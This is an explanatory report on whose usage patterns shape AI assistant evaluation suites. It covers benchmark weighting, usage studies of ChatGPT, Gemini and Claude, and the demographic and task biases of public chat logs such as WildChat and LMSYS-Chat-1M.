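# Whose usage patterns define the default user in AI assistant evaluation suites

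## What does it mean for an evaluation suite to have a default user?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Companies that build assistants, organisations that buy them and researchers who study them compare them largely by their scores on standard tests. Each test consists of a set of requests and a way to mark the answers.

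An evaluation suite's default user is the kind of person its requests and marking imply, someone with a particular language, level of writing skill, device, and set of goals. A team can create a default user without ever discussing users. For example, if it copies its questions from American school exams, its default user is someone who reads American exam English.

Sociologists of technology developed a related idea in the early 1990s. Steve Woolgar argued in 1991 that designers "configure" the user of a machine, partly by "defining the identity of future users", as Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams recount in *Method Matters in the Social Study of Technology*. *Notes on "The De-scription of Technical Objects"* reproduces a 1992 passage in which Madeleine Akrich calls the innovator's picture of the world, once built into the object, a "script". In 2000, Mackay and colleagues showed that this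 view was too one-sided, because users and pressures inside the designer's own organisation also configure the designer. Their correction fits AI tests well, since much of a default user comes from whatever material the builders had available.

### From prompts to a score

The basic unit of an evaluation suite is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks from machine-learning and language-processing conferences, adds a third element, the ability that the tasks and rule are meant to measure. In its example, GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are grade-school word problems, and the rule is exact match, which gives credit only to an answer identical to the reference answer.

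Builders first gather prompts, the texts a user would type to the assistant. Testers then give each prompt to each model and record the answers. A person or a program scores the answers, and the testers average the scores. Each step involves choices, which *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) groups together as the evaluation protocol. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that the protocol match the conditions in which people will use the model as closely as is practical.

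Scoring is easy when a question has one right answer, and 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used exact match for at least some items. A letter of condolence has no reference answer, so a person or a model has to judge it. Of the reviewed benchmarks, 13.0% used human ratings and 17.1% used an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares answers in place of a person. The reviewed papers date from 2024 or earlier, so the share using LLM judges is probably higher now.

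A preference dataset records judgments about which of two or more answers is better, and developers use such datasets to train and rank models. The person who compares the answers is often not the person who needed one. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rater can prefer an answer that the original asker could not use. In its two-week pilot, 26 college students reported on their own ChatGPT conversations. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet they failed to get what they wanted in 23.1% of tasks. The group was small and chose which conversations to submit, so the percentages will not carry over to other people, but the pilot shows that average satisfaction can be high even when many tasks fail.

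Builders usually publish their data with a dataset card, which describes how they collected the data, from whom, and with what limits. In principle, a reader could work out the default user from the card. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, tried something similar using the papers, cards and code repositories of 11 text benchmarks and five image-text collections. They could inspect where the content came from for all 16. All 16 also mentioned an intended user or setting, but none supported this with anything a reader could check, such as data fields or separate subsets. A reader can therefore learn that a question came from a medical exam without learning which doctors or patients the score should describe.

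An evaluation suite is a set of benchmarks whose results testers report together to describe how good an assistant is. One example is the current Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). At least four of the nine use an LLM judge.

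### The score as a weighted average

Suppose the prompts in a test fall into several strata, where a stratum is one slice of use, such as Spanish-language health questions asked on a phone. If the testers average over all prompts, the overall score S is

S = Σ (w_g × s_g),

where w_g is the share of stratum g in the test, s_g is the model's average score in that stratum, and the shares add up to 1. This holds whether or not anyone thought about strata. A plain average over 1,000 prompts, 800 of which are fluent English typed at a desktop computer, gives that kind of use a weight of 0.8.

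Suppose Model A is excellent for fluent English speakers at a desktop and poor for everyone else, while Model B is slightly worse for those speakers and much better for everyone else.

| | Fluent English, desktop | All other prompts | Overall, 80/20 mix | Overall, 50/50 mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 84 | 75 |
| Model B | 84 | 76 | 82.4 | 80 |

A leads by 1.6 points with the 80/20 mix and B leads by 5 with the 50/50 mix, although both models' answers are the same in each case. The order flips when the share of fluent desktop prompts falls below 8/11, or about 73%.

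This kind of reversal is possible only when each model leads in at least one group. If model A had led in both, its overall score would still mislead, because a reader would see 84 while the second group was getting 60.

Such reversals happen in practice. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compared methods for finding the right skill for an AI agent in a library of skills. With the same predictions, one method led when a certain type of query had no weight, and another led once that type had half the weight or more. *BenchScope* (2026) applied random sets of weights to a ranking of thousands of models over six benchmarks. The top model changed in 12% of draws when the weights stayed close to equal and in 19% when they varied moderately. Removing one benchmark moved the leader to fourth place. These experiments changed the mix of tasks, not the mix of people, so they show that weighting can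 change real rankings but not how much the mix of users matters.

That depends on whether models do better for some users than for others, and there is evidence that they do. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite the prompts of three benchmarks in the styles of 1,200 invented people, who differed in traits such as education, age and native language. They dropped rewrites that lost information needed for the answer. Most of the styles still produced lower scores than standard American English, and some produced low scores across most of the models. The rewrites may not match how such people write, so the result is better evidence that models are sensitive to style than that any real group gets worse results.

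Neither mix is right until somebody names the target population, the people or conversations that the score is meant to describe. The 80/20 mix may suit a law firm and be useless for a public helpline. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) expresses every measurement as the amount of a concept in instances from a population, and argues that an unclear population damages a result just as an unclear concept does.

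Careful statistics do not remove the default user from an evaluation suite. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators often report one number without making clear which they mean. The distinction is useful, but "similar" means similar to the questions already in the test. If every question came from fluent English speakers, even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy would apply only to that group.

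### Where the default user comes in

A default user can enter at four places: the source of the prompts, the filtering, the judges and the weights.

Benchmark builders often write the prompts themselves. Among the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues, 43.3% included items that the builders wrote by hand, 42.6% reused items from earlier benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing material, and 31.2% had an LLM generate some (many used more than one source). Only 17.1% sampled at random from a defined set of tasks for any part of the test. Reusing items can carry one team's default user into another team's benchmark. Hand-written items reflect the people who wrote them. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a test of whether AI agents grasp what users leave unsaid, acknowledges that its scenarios come from its authors' perspectives and may not represent users of other cultures,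 ages and technical backgrounds. Builders can also draw on logs of real conversations between people and an assistant, such as the public WildChat collection, but these also depend on who contributed and have gaps.

In the next step, filtering, 46.2% of the reviewed benchmarks used fixed rules to select at least some items from a larger pool. Even sensible rules can change whose prompts remain. A rule that discards unclear prompts would remove more prompts from people who misspell words, switch between languages or send half a thought at a time than from people who write tidy paragraphs.

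The scoring method, whether a matching rule or an LLM judge, determines what counts as a good answer. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers to DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and changed only the spelling or the format of a date or time, keeping the meaning the same. The exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%. Valid answers clearly lost credit, though the size of the fall is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 36 to 92 points. An LLM judge can accept more variation, but it has other weaknesses. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that padding an answer with repetition fooled the judges in one set of tests, and recommends checking judges against human votes. The result of that check depends on whose votes are used. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting LLM judges, observes that evaluators frequently rely on earlier studies for a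 judge's validity and don't check it again in new settings. A judge that agrees with fluent American raters on office tasks may not agree with a Kenyan farmer about farming advice.

The weights given to different tests also help define the default user. In the Artificial Analysis index, 66 command-line tasks and 1,000 open-answer questions each make up 10% of the total, so one task counts about 15 times as much as one question. Artificial Analysis describes the index as primarily text-based and English-language. It also tests models in 16 languages and on 5,000 health conversations from a benchmark named HealthBench, but it reports those results separately and leaves them out of the headline score. Someone who uses that score to pick an assistant for a Hindi-speaking clinic is therefore relying on a figure in which Hindi has a weight of about zero, although all of this is public and an index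 of intelligence has no duty to mirror daily use.

An averaging formula can give some tasks more weight than others even if nobody set those weights. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in which coding agents try to make software run faster, uses a harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their scores. A score close to zero has a very large reciprocal, so the lowest scores affect the mean most. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) calculated that the ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of that sum, depending on the submission. Penalizing near-failures is defensible, but readers who see only the number of tasks won't know that ten of them mostly determine the score.

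### Rare use and common but untested use

Real people can differ from a default user in many ways. The following chapters discuss five: task, time of day, device, language, and literacy, meaning how fluently a person reads and writes. Anyone can tell a prompt's language by reading it, but once a builder has copied the prompt into a test, readers usually can't tell what device it came from or when it was sent.

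No finite test covers everything, so a gap is not a fault in itself. A general test can leave out use that is rare everywhere, such as questions about restoring a harmonium, which may be one conversation in ten thousand. Common but untested use, by contrast, makes up a sizeable share of real conversations but little or none of the test.

If a test omits a stratum whose true share of use is p, and the model scores d points lower there than elsewhere, the test overstates the model's weighted average by p × d. With a gap of 30 points, leaving out the harmonium questions inflates the score by 0.003 points, while leaving out a stratum with a fifth of all use inflates it by 6 points, nearly four times the margin by which model A beat model B in the 80/20 mix.

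This calculation concerns only averages. Messages from people in immediate danger may be a tiny share of conversations, but a bad answer to one can lead to a death. If an average weighted these messages by their true share, they would barely affect it, so they need a separate test.

A test alone doesn't show whether a stratum missing from it is rare in actual use or common but untested. Finding out requires a usage study, which measures what people do with an assistant by sampling their conversations. An auditor can then calculate a coverage ratio, which is a stratum's share of the test divided by its share of the target population.

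## Who uses AI assistants, and for what?

There are two main ways to study usage. A company can analyse its own assistant's logs, or users can donate their conversation histories to researchers. Company logs are much larger, but outsiders see only the totals the company publishes. Donors can report their own age and gender, which a company may have to guess, but people who agree to share private chats may not resemble those who refuse.

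### Where the figures come from

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers use of the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's summary of the paper, *How people are using ChatGPT*. Automated tools sorted the messages by purpose and topic, and no researcher read them.

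OpenAI now updates these figures. The latest version, *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026), runs from July 2024 to September 2026 and covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines the underlying files, which summarise a million messages a month from accounts with a declared age of 18 or over. OpenAI excludes enterprise accounts, its coding agent Codex, deleted accounts and users who have opted out of model training, and warns that the result probably under-represents business and technical use.

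Google's sample is larger but covers a much shorter period. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, analysed 14,653,926 interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026. They pooled the Gemini app, AI Mode (a conversational form of Google search) and unpaid use of the Gemini API, which programmers use to connect their own software to the model. Their task figures exclude paid API use, which includes enterprise customers, as well as Google Workspace, Google Translate and the AI summaries in ordinary search results. For privacy, they also discarded any cluster of similar conversations with fewer than ten users, so the figures miss some of the rarest uses.

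Anthropic, which makes Claude, samples conversations every day for its Economic Index. The June 2026 edition covers a period in the spring that included the US tax deadline on 15 April. Most of its results cover ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, and it reports results for Claude Code, a programming tool, separately.

The largest set of shared chat histories is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, an opt-in panel in the United States. Its published figures cover 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations by 65,689 adults between July 2025 and June 2026. A language model assigned each conversation one of 28 main subjects, based only on the person's messages.

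Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT* (the same title as the OpenAI paper), collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They recruited participants through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Two thirds of the participants were men, and the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. All were digitally literate and willing to share their chats for money, so the results don't represent the four countries' populations.

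| Study | Sample | Period | Share of use outside work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatterji and colleagues (ChatGPT) | Messages from 1.5 million conversations | Nov 2022 to July 2025 | 73% in July 2025 |
| OpenAI, monthly data (ChatGPT) | 1 million messages a month | July 2024 to Sept 2026 | 67.8% in Sept 2026 |
| Iscenko and colleagues (Gemini, AI Mode) | 14.65 million interactions | 6 to 19 April 2026 | Over 86% |
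| Anthropic (Claude chat and Cowork) | Some conversations from every day | Spring 2026 | Personal use about 35% on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends; coursework is extra |
| Rutgers University (ChatGPT, US) | 3.4 million conversations, 65,689 adults | July 2025 to June 2026 | Main results are by subject |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (ChatGPT, four countries) | 202,590 conversations, 1,252 users | Dec 2022 to Feb 2026 | About 79%, including coursework |

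### What people ask for

Work accounts for a minority of use in every sample except perhaps Claude's. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of the OpenAI paper, reports that about 73% of ChatGPT messages in July 2025 were probably unrelated to work. In the four-country sample, work and coursework each made up about a fifth of conversations, and most conversations in each country were personal.

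People ask AI assistants for different things at work and in their own time. Anthropic classified the main output of each conversation and found that work conversations most often produced documents and reports (20%). Personal conversations most often produced explanations (25%) or recommendations (22%), and only 6% produced a document, so a test made up of report-writing tasks would miss nearly all personal use.

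The largest category of ChatGPT messages is what OpenAI calls practical guidance, which covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness questions. It made up 28.1% of messages in September 2026, according to Rijo. Since July 2024, writing had fallen from 34.1% to 21.4%, and requests for images and other media had risen from 2.0% to 8.8%.

Programming is a small part of consumer use. Programming, maths and data analysis together fell from 13.5% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026. Some of this fall may be due to programmers moving from ChatGPT to Codex, which the data don't cover. On Claude, code and other technical work made up about a sixth of chat and Cowork conversations, even without counting Claude Code.

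Health was the largest of the 28 subjects in the Rutgers panel, at 10.2% of conversations. Users asked a question in four in five of these conversations and asked ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6%. Some health questions concern paperwork more than medicine. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes users who decode medical bills, look for overcharges and appeal insurers' refusals, and cites an OpenAI count of 1.6 to 1.9 million health insurance questions a week. A benchmark drawn from medical exams would contain few such questions.

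Education accounts for a similar share of use. Chatterji and colleagues put tutoring and teaching at about a tenth of ChatGPT messages. Coursework had a higher share in the four-country study, 19.6%, probably in part because many of the donors were students. The share also depends on the month, since schoolwork questions in the Rutgers panel fell by half over the winter break.

Dealings with government are easy to overlook because most taxonomies split them across several categories. Rutgers University found that 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law, and that 53% of those concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. That is about 4.1% of all conversations, slightly below the 4.6% of ChatGPT messages about programming, maths and data analysis. However, the first figure is a share of American conversations and the second is a share of messages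 worldwide.

Google's data point the same way, but less precisely. Iscenko and colleagues compared the share of interactions about each activity outside work with the share of time that Americans spend on it. For government services and civic obligations, the share of interactions was almost twenty times the share of time. This ratio doesn't show how common such interactions were. If people spent a thousandth of their time on these matters, a factor of twenty would mean 2% of interactions. The two-week sample also included the American tax deadline. On Claude, tax conversations were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May, so Google's factor could be lower at other times of year, depending on how its classifier treated tax questions.

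### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the products. AI Mode is part of a search engine, and people have long used search engines for shopping, travel and household problems, so a high non-work share is to be expected. Claude attracts programmers. Computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of its usage but 4% of American jobs. Someone who uses Claude at the office and Gemini at home would appear as two quite different users in two of these studies.

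OpenAI's two sets of figures differ. The series in Chatterji and colleagues starts with a non-work share of 53% in June 2024. The newer data give a work share of 51.6% in July 2024, which leaves 48.4% for everything else. OpenAI used the same classification prompts both times, so a difference of nearly five points between neighbouring months probably reflects a change in the sample or in the model that applied the prompts. The apparent drop in non-work use from 73% in July 2025 to 67.8% in September 2026 may therefore not mean that people shifted back towards using it for work.

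The unit counted can matter even more. OpenAI counts messages, while Anthropic, Rutgers, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella count conversations. The median Claude chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds. Suppose one person sends 13 messages in one conversation to write a blog post for work, and 13 other people each send a single question about dinner. Work is then half of all messages but only one in 14 conversations, or 7%.

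Counting people instead of conversations also changes the results. In the Rutgers panel, 49% of people had at least one conversation in which health was the main or a secondary subject, although it was the main subject of only a tenth of conversations. Shares of conversations also give more weight to heavy users. In the four-country sample, a quarter of the donors had about 15 conversations or fewer and another quarter had 193 or more, so the second group affects the averages far more.

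The choice of classifier also affects usage figures, and for health the effect can be large. The Rutgers figure of 10.2% counts conversations that are mainly about health and medicine. When the same project used a classifier to check every conversation for health content, including emotional support, the share was 22%. Without emotional support, which made up a fifth of that wider group, the share would still be 17.6%, so most of the gap must have another cause. Presumably many people mention their health while asking for something else, such as a meal plan or a letter to an employer. According to Axios, OpenAI's own figure is lower than both, with health care accounting for just over 5% of messages worldwide.

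A builder who wants to know whether a suite has enough health questions can therefore get very different answers. If 5% of the prompts concern health, the coverage ratio is about 1 with OpenAI's figure, 0.5 with the narrower Rutgers figure and 0.23 with the wider one. The right figure depends on what the suite is for. The wider definition is more useful for testing whether an assistant notices a medical problem that the user mentions in passing.

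The same problem affects how the studies describe a user's intent. OpenAI divides messages into asking for information, asking the assistant to do something, and "expressing", for anything else. In the 2025 paper, expressing made up 11% of use. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella defined it more narrowly, as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and put the rest in a separate category, but it still made up roughly a fifth of conversations by the end of their study period. A narrower definition should lower the share, not raise it. The higher number could be due to any of three other differences: they labelled whole conversations by the majority of their messages, studied different people, and had later data.

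### What fixed categories hide

A company with hundreds of millions of users needs usage categories broad enough to work everywhere. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied OpenAI's 24 topics to their donated conversations, usage in the four countries combined looked much like usage in the rest of the world: 28.8% practical guidance, 22.0% seeking information, 21.5% writing and 8.5% technical help. These broad categories alone might suggest that a test built for the average ChatGPT user would also suit people in these countries.

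They then looked for topics without a fixed list. For each country separately, they converted the opening turns of every conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouped similar conversations into 500 small clusters, and merged these into 36 to 53 topics. Language models drafted and checked the topic names, and the researchers reviewed them.

The countries now looked quite different. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. Current affairs came second in Nigeria, at 7.0%. Earning money online made up 5.7% in India and 5.9% in Pakistan. In Brazil, 5.5% of conversations were about emotions and self-reflection, a topic that did not reach the top 15 anywhere else. Religious questions were prominent only in Nigeria and Pakistan.

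OpenAI's scheme captures some of this. For example, it has a label for translation, but the label falls under writing and does not distinguish Urdu from French. A test builder who saw only that writing was popular might add more English essays, which would not help the Pakistani users who want a translation.

Open-ended clustering also has weaknesses. The number of topics varied by country, and dividing conversations into fewer topics makes the topics larger, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Health made up 9.2% of Brazilian conversations as a single topic, but 17.3% after the researchers merged related topics into a broad theme. The method is more useful for discovering uses than for measuring exactly how common they are.

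Giving each conversation one label also hides how people mix purposes. One of the researchers read 100 expressive conversations from each country and found that nearly all contained a request as well. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Another asked what to do after paying a large sum to an online seller who had stopped replying. Such personal details make a specific answer possible. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude that tests which separate emotional support from practical tasks will miss the typical conversation in these countries. "Typical" is too strong for about a fifth of conversations, and a single reader did the coding, but a fifth is enough to count as common use.

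### Who is missing

All of these studies leave out people who do not use an assistant. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of American adults said they had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. About half of adults in one of the world's richest countries, then, had not used one. Use elsewhere is very uneven, and in Google's data the fifth of countries with the lowest adoption produced only 2% of conversations.

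Usage is also uneven across age groups. Among ChatGPT users who gave their age, people aged 18 to 24 sent 30.6% of messages in September 2026, and people aged 65 and over sent 2.7%, although the older group's share had tripled since July 2024. Despite their heavy use, young adults were the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves, according to Pew survey results in McClain (2026), *How Americans' opinions and use of AI differ by age*.

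Because usage logs leave out non-users, they can make a test look better than it is. If an assistant serves some group badly, people in that group may stop using it, and their share of the logs shrinks. A test that neglects them then seems to match real use quite well. Researchers cannot tell from usage data who has no need of an assistant and who tried one and found it useless.

Enterprise accounts are largely missing too. OpenAI's consumer figures exclude organisations, which it covers in separate data, and Google could not see the content of paid API requests. Lawyers who use an assistant through their firm's account may be almost absent from the consumer figures, even if they use it all day. OpenAI's monthly data and the Rutgers figures also exclude children, which presumably lowers the share of schoolwork.

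None of the studies covers people who use an assistant through a messaging app. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that their data does not include users of the assistants inside WhatsApp or people who rely on Gemini or a search engine. These users may well ask for different things, and a study of ChatGPT accounts leaves out phone owners who never open a separate AI app.

Researchers have measured several populations of AI assistant users reasonably well, and no single user represents them all. An evaluation suite can therefore fit one population and not another. The Artificial Analysis index gives coding a quarter of its weight. Its coverage ratio for coding (weight divided by share of use) is about 5.4 for consumer ChatGPT, where 4.6% of messages concern programming, maths and data analysis. The ratio is 1.5 for Claude, where a sixth of conversations produce code or other technical work,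 and 0.25 for a team that uses an assistant only to write software.

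## Whose conversations are in the public chat logs?

Usage studies publish percentages, but a test builder needs the prompts themselves. The companies with the most conversations rarely release them. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to competition and the proprietary nature of the data. Privacy is another obvious reason. Researchers can run their own assistant and record what people type, but a large model is expensive to run, and few people will choose a weak free model over a better commercial one.

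A few public chat logs supply the "real user" prompts for much open evaluation. The benchmark WildBench takes its prompts from WildChat, and Zheng and colleagues made a test of 200 hard prompts from their own log, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Developers also use the logs to train simulated users, language models that play the person's part in a test conversation. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) cites separate projects that trained simulated users on WildChat, on LMSYS-Chat-1M and on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to publish.

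### A free chatbot on a developer site

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered the public two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. They hosted both on Hugging Face, a website where developers share machine-learning models and datasets. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept a data-collection agreement and then confirm in a pop-up that the researchers could publish their data. The researchers collected about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to the summer of 2025. Its public version contains about 3.2 million conversations and leaves out toxic ones.

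To end up in WildChat, a person had to find the page, want a free chatbot and agree to publication. Zhao and colleagues infer from the host site that "the majority of users are likely associated with the IT community." People also posted the link in several Reddit forums, whose members may be over-represented. Anonymity probably also attracted people who wanted sexual conversations. Two automatic filters between them flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic, and most of the messages flagged by one of them were sexual.

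Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) suggest in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that free access without a login may also have drawn people on low incomes and people in countries where ChatGPT is banned. The users' locations fit the suggestion about bans. The United States accounts for 21.6% of the data, Russia for 15.6%, China for 10.0% and Hong Kong for 4.6%. None of the nine places Zhao and colleagues list is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The locations come from IP addresses, so VPN users may be counted under the wrong country.

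WildChat records the text, time, model, country and state of each conversation, along with browser headers that show the browser version and the languages it accepts. It also records a hashed IP address, a code that replaces the real address but is the same each time that address appears. It has no field for age, gender, education or occupation, so someone building an evaluation suite can check whether the log has enough prompts from Germany, but not whether it has enough from pensioners or nurses.

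Zhao and colleagues expected many coding questions, but only 6.7% of the opening prompts they classified from a sample of English WildChat conversations were about coding. Another 6.1% were about mathematical reasoning, and 61.9% fell under "assisting or creative writing". Technical requests made up a similar share of ChatGPT messages in July 2024, but writing made up only about a third. The categories don't match exactly, but WildChat seems to overrepresent writing rather than code.

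A small number of people and prompts produced much of that writing. Gupta and colleagues found that 34% of the English conversations in the first release involved fiction, including role-play and erotica, and that 2% of the users who asked for fiction held more than 80% of those conversations. When each user was limited to one conversation, the share of fiction fell to 7.1%. One viral prompt, which asks ChatGPT to write instructions for the image generator Midjourney, is also common. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, sampled about 1,000 English conversations from each of 27 months and found versions of it in 4,335 of 26,958, or 16%. A builder who draws prompts at random from WildChat therefore lets a few enthusiasts heavily influence who the default user is.

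### A site for comparing models

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from April to August 2023. Zheng and colleagues collected them on a website where anyone could talk to 25 models for free. Visitors could chat with one model, compare two they had picked, or judge which of two anonymous models answered better in Chatbot Arena. Nobody had to register, and visitors consented by accepting the terms of use. To keep people coming back, the researchers made the site game-like and regularly published model rankings.

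This attracted people interested in the models themselves. Zheng and colleagues write that "the majority of users of our website are LLM hobbyists and researchers", and they warn that results may not carry over to everyday users or other professions. In their analysis of 100,000 English conversations, most questions concerned coding and software. Some groups of prompts followed the same template so closely that the researchers suspected scripts had submitted them in batches.

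The site also influenced what its visitors asked. Someone comparing two models may ask a riddle whose answer they already know, and a person who just needs a letter to a landlord has no reason to visit a comparison site. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes the LMSYS conversations as shorter, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, and WildChat as closer to real needs. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) chose WildChat over LMSYS-Chat-1M for a similar reason. However, WildChat's chatbot also differed from a commercial assistant because it had no accounts and no memory of earlier conversations.

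LMSYS-Chat-1M records less about its users than WildChat does. According to *RAW* (2026), a study of chatbot refusals in both logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M has no timestamps and no way to tell which conversations came from the same person. An auditor therefore cannot limit it to one conversation per user, a step that cut the share of fiction in WildChat by four fifths.

### Conversations that people chose to publish

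ShareGPT's conversations took place on ChatGPT itself rather than on an artificial test site, and users published them afterwards on ShareGPT.com. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to five assistants: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They searched the Internet Archive for public share links and retrieved 142,808 conversations, of which 72% came from ChatGPT and fewer than 1,000 from Claude.

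Yan and colleagues argue that logs like WildChat have observer bias, since people who know researchers will read their chats may behave better than usual. But this effect may not be strong, because OpenAI's moderation tool flagged WildChat messages as toxic more often than those in any of the other logs, even though WildChat's users had agreed twice to publication.

| Log | How it obtained conversations | Conversations | User messages flagged by OpenAI's tool |
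| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat, first release | Free chatbot on Hugging Face | 1.04 million | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Free site for trying and comparing models | 1 million | 3.08% |
| ShareChat | Public links from five assistants | 142,808 | 2.9% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who published their chats | 94,145 | 0.16% |

People who decide whether to share a conversation after it ends may censor themselves less during it, but they can pick one that went well or made them look clever and leave out one about a health problem. Such selection would help explain the low rate in ShareGPT, although Suh and Chang report that its compilers also removed some inappropriate examples. Shared conversations are also longer, averaging 4.62 turns (a message and its reply) in ShareChat compared with 1.61 in WildChat-4.8M.

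### WildChat and Bing Copilot compared

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how WildChat differs from a mainstream product. They compared WildChat-4.8M with Bing Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's search engine. They took all conversations in Copilot's English-language interface from January to September 2024 and excluded everyone who had used it in the first three months, so that most remaining users would be new.

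Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained few frequent users. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, plus a group active on 50 or more. This gave them 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. A separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day represented Copilot use as a whole. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each conversation by intent, subject and whether the assistant had completed the task.

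Copilot and WildChat users wanted different things. In the last ten days of the Copilot data, in September 2024, 49.2% of conversations were simple factual lookups and 11.6% asked for text. In WildChat, at the end of August, 16.6% were simple factual lookups and 55.3% asked for text. Some Copilot users asked the chatbot to take them to a website, but WildChat users almost never did.

The subjects of conversations also differed. Hicke and Tomlinson called Copilot users low-activity if they were active on 1 to 10 days and high-activity if they were active on 26 or more. For some of the 30 subjects, the table lists the average share of a user's conversations that were about that subject.

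| Subject | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

For most of these subjects, frequent Copilot users fall between occasional Copilot users and WildChat users. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat most resembles frequent Copilot users. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of distance between distributions, supports this, since WildChat was closer to frequent Copilot users than to occasional ones in both intent (0.26 versus 0.34) and subject (0.19 versus 0.28). The resemblance is only relative, however. Even occasional WildChat users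 devoted more than three times as large a share of their use to creative writing as frequent Copilot users did.

Hicke and Tomlinson describe WildChat as skewed towards highly proficient "power" users, but people who bring similar tasks to a chatbot aren't necessarily proficient. Potts and Sudhof had a language model grade WildChat users on how skilfully they worked with the assistant, such as by refining their requests and questioning its answers, and very few reached the top grade. The two results are compatible if WildChat over-represents people who use chatbots for writing and programming, whether or not they are good at using them.

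Today's casual users are unlikely to come to resemble WildChat's users as they gain experience. In the Copilot data, individuals changed little over six months, and people who would become frequent users behaved differently from the start. The share of requests for text nearly doubled from 6.1% across the whole population, but mainly because newcomers had different habits from earlier users. Tests built on WildChat may therefore fit future users better than present ones.

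### A chatbot that became a free API

Much of WildChat-4.8M appears to come from developers who used the free chatbot as an API for their own software, rather than from people chatting with an assistant. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which made up 39% of the dataset. Some were used to screen job adverts, and others to translate recipes or label names in financial documents.

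The most common template, found in 200,698 conversations, was an instruction for the model to play a character named Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. Potts and Sudhof's best guess is that someone used the service to run an online agent. Different players seem to have written the messages that followed. They may well be real people, but they were chatting in a game and may not have known that WildChat existed.

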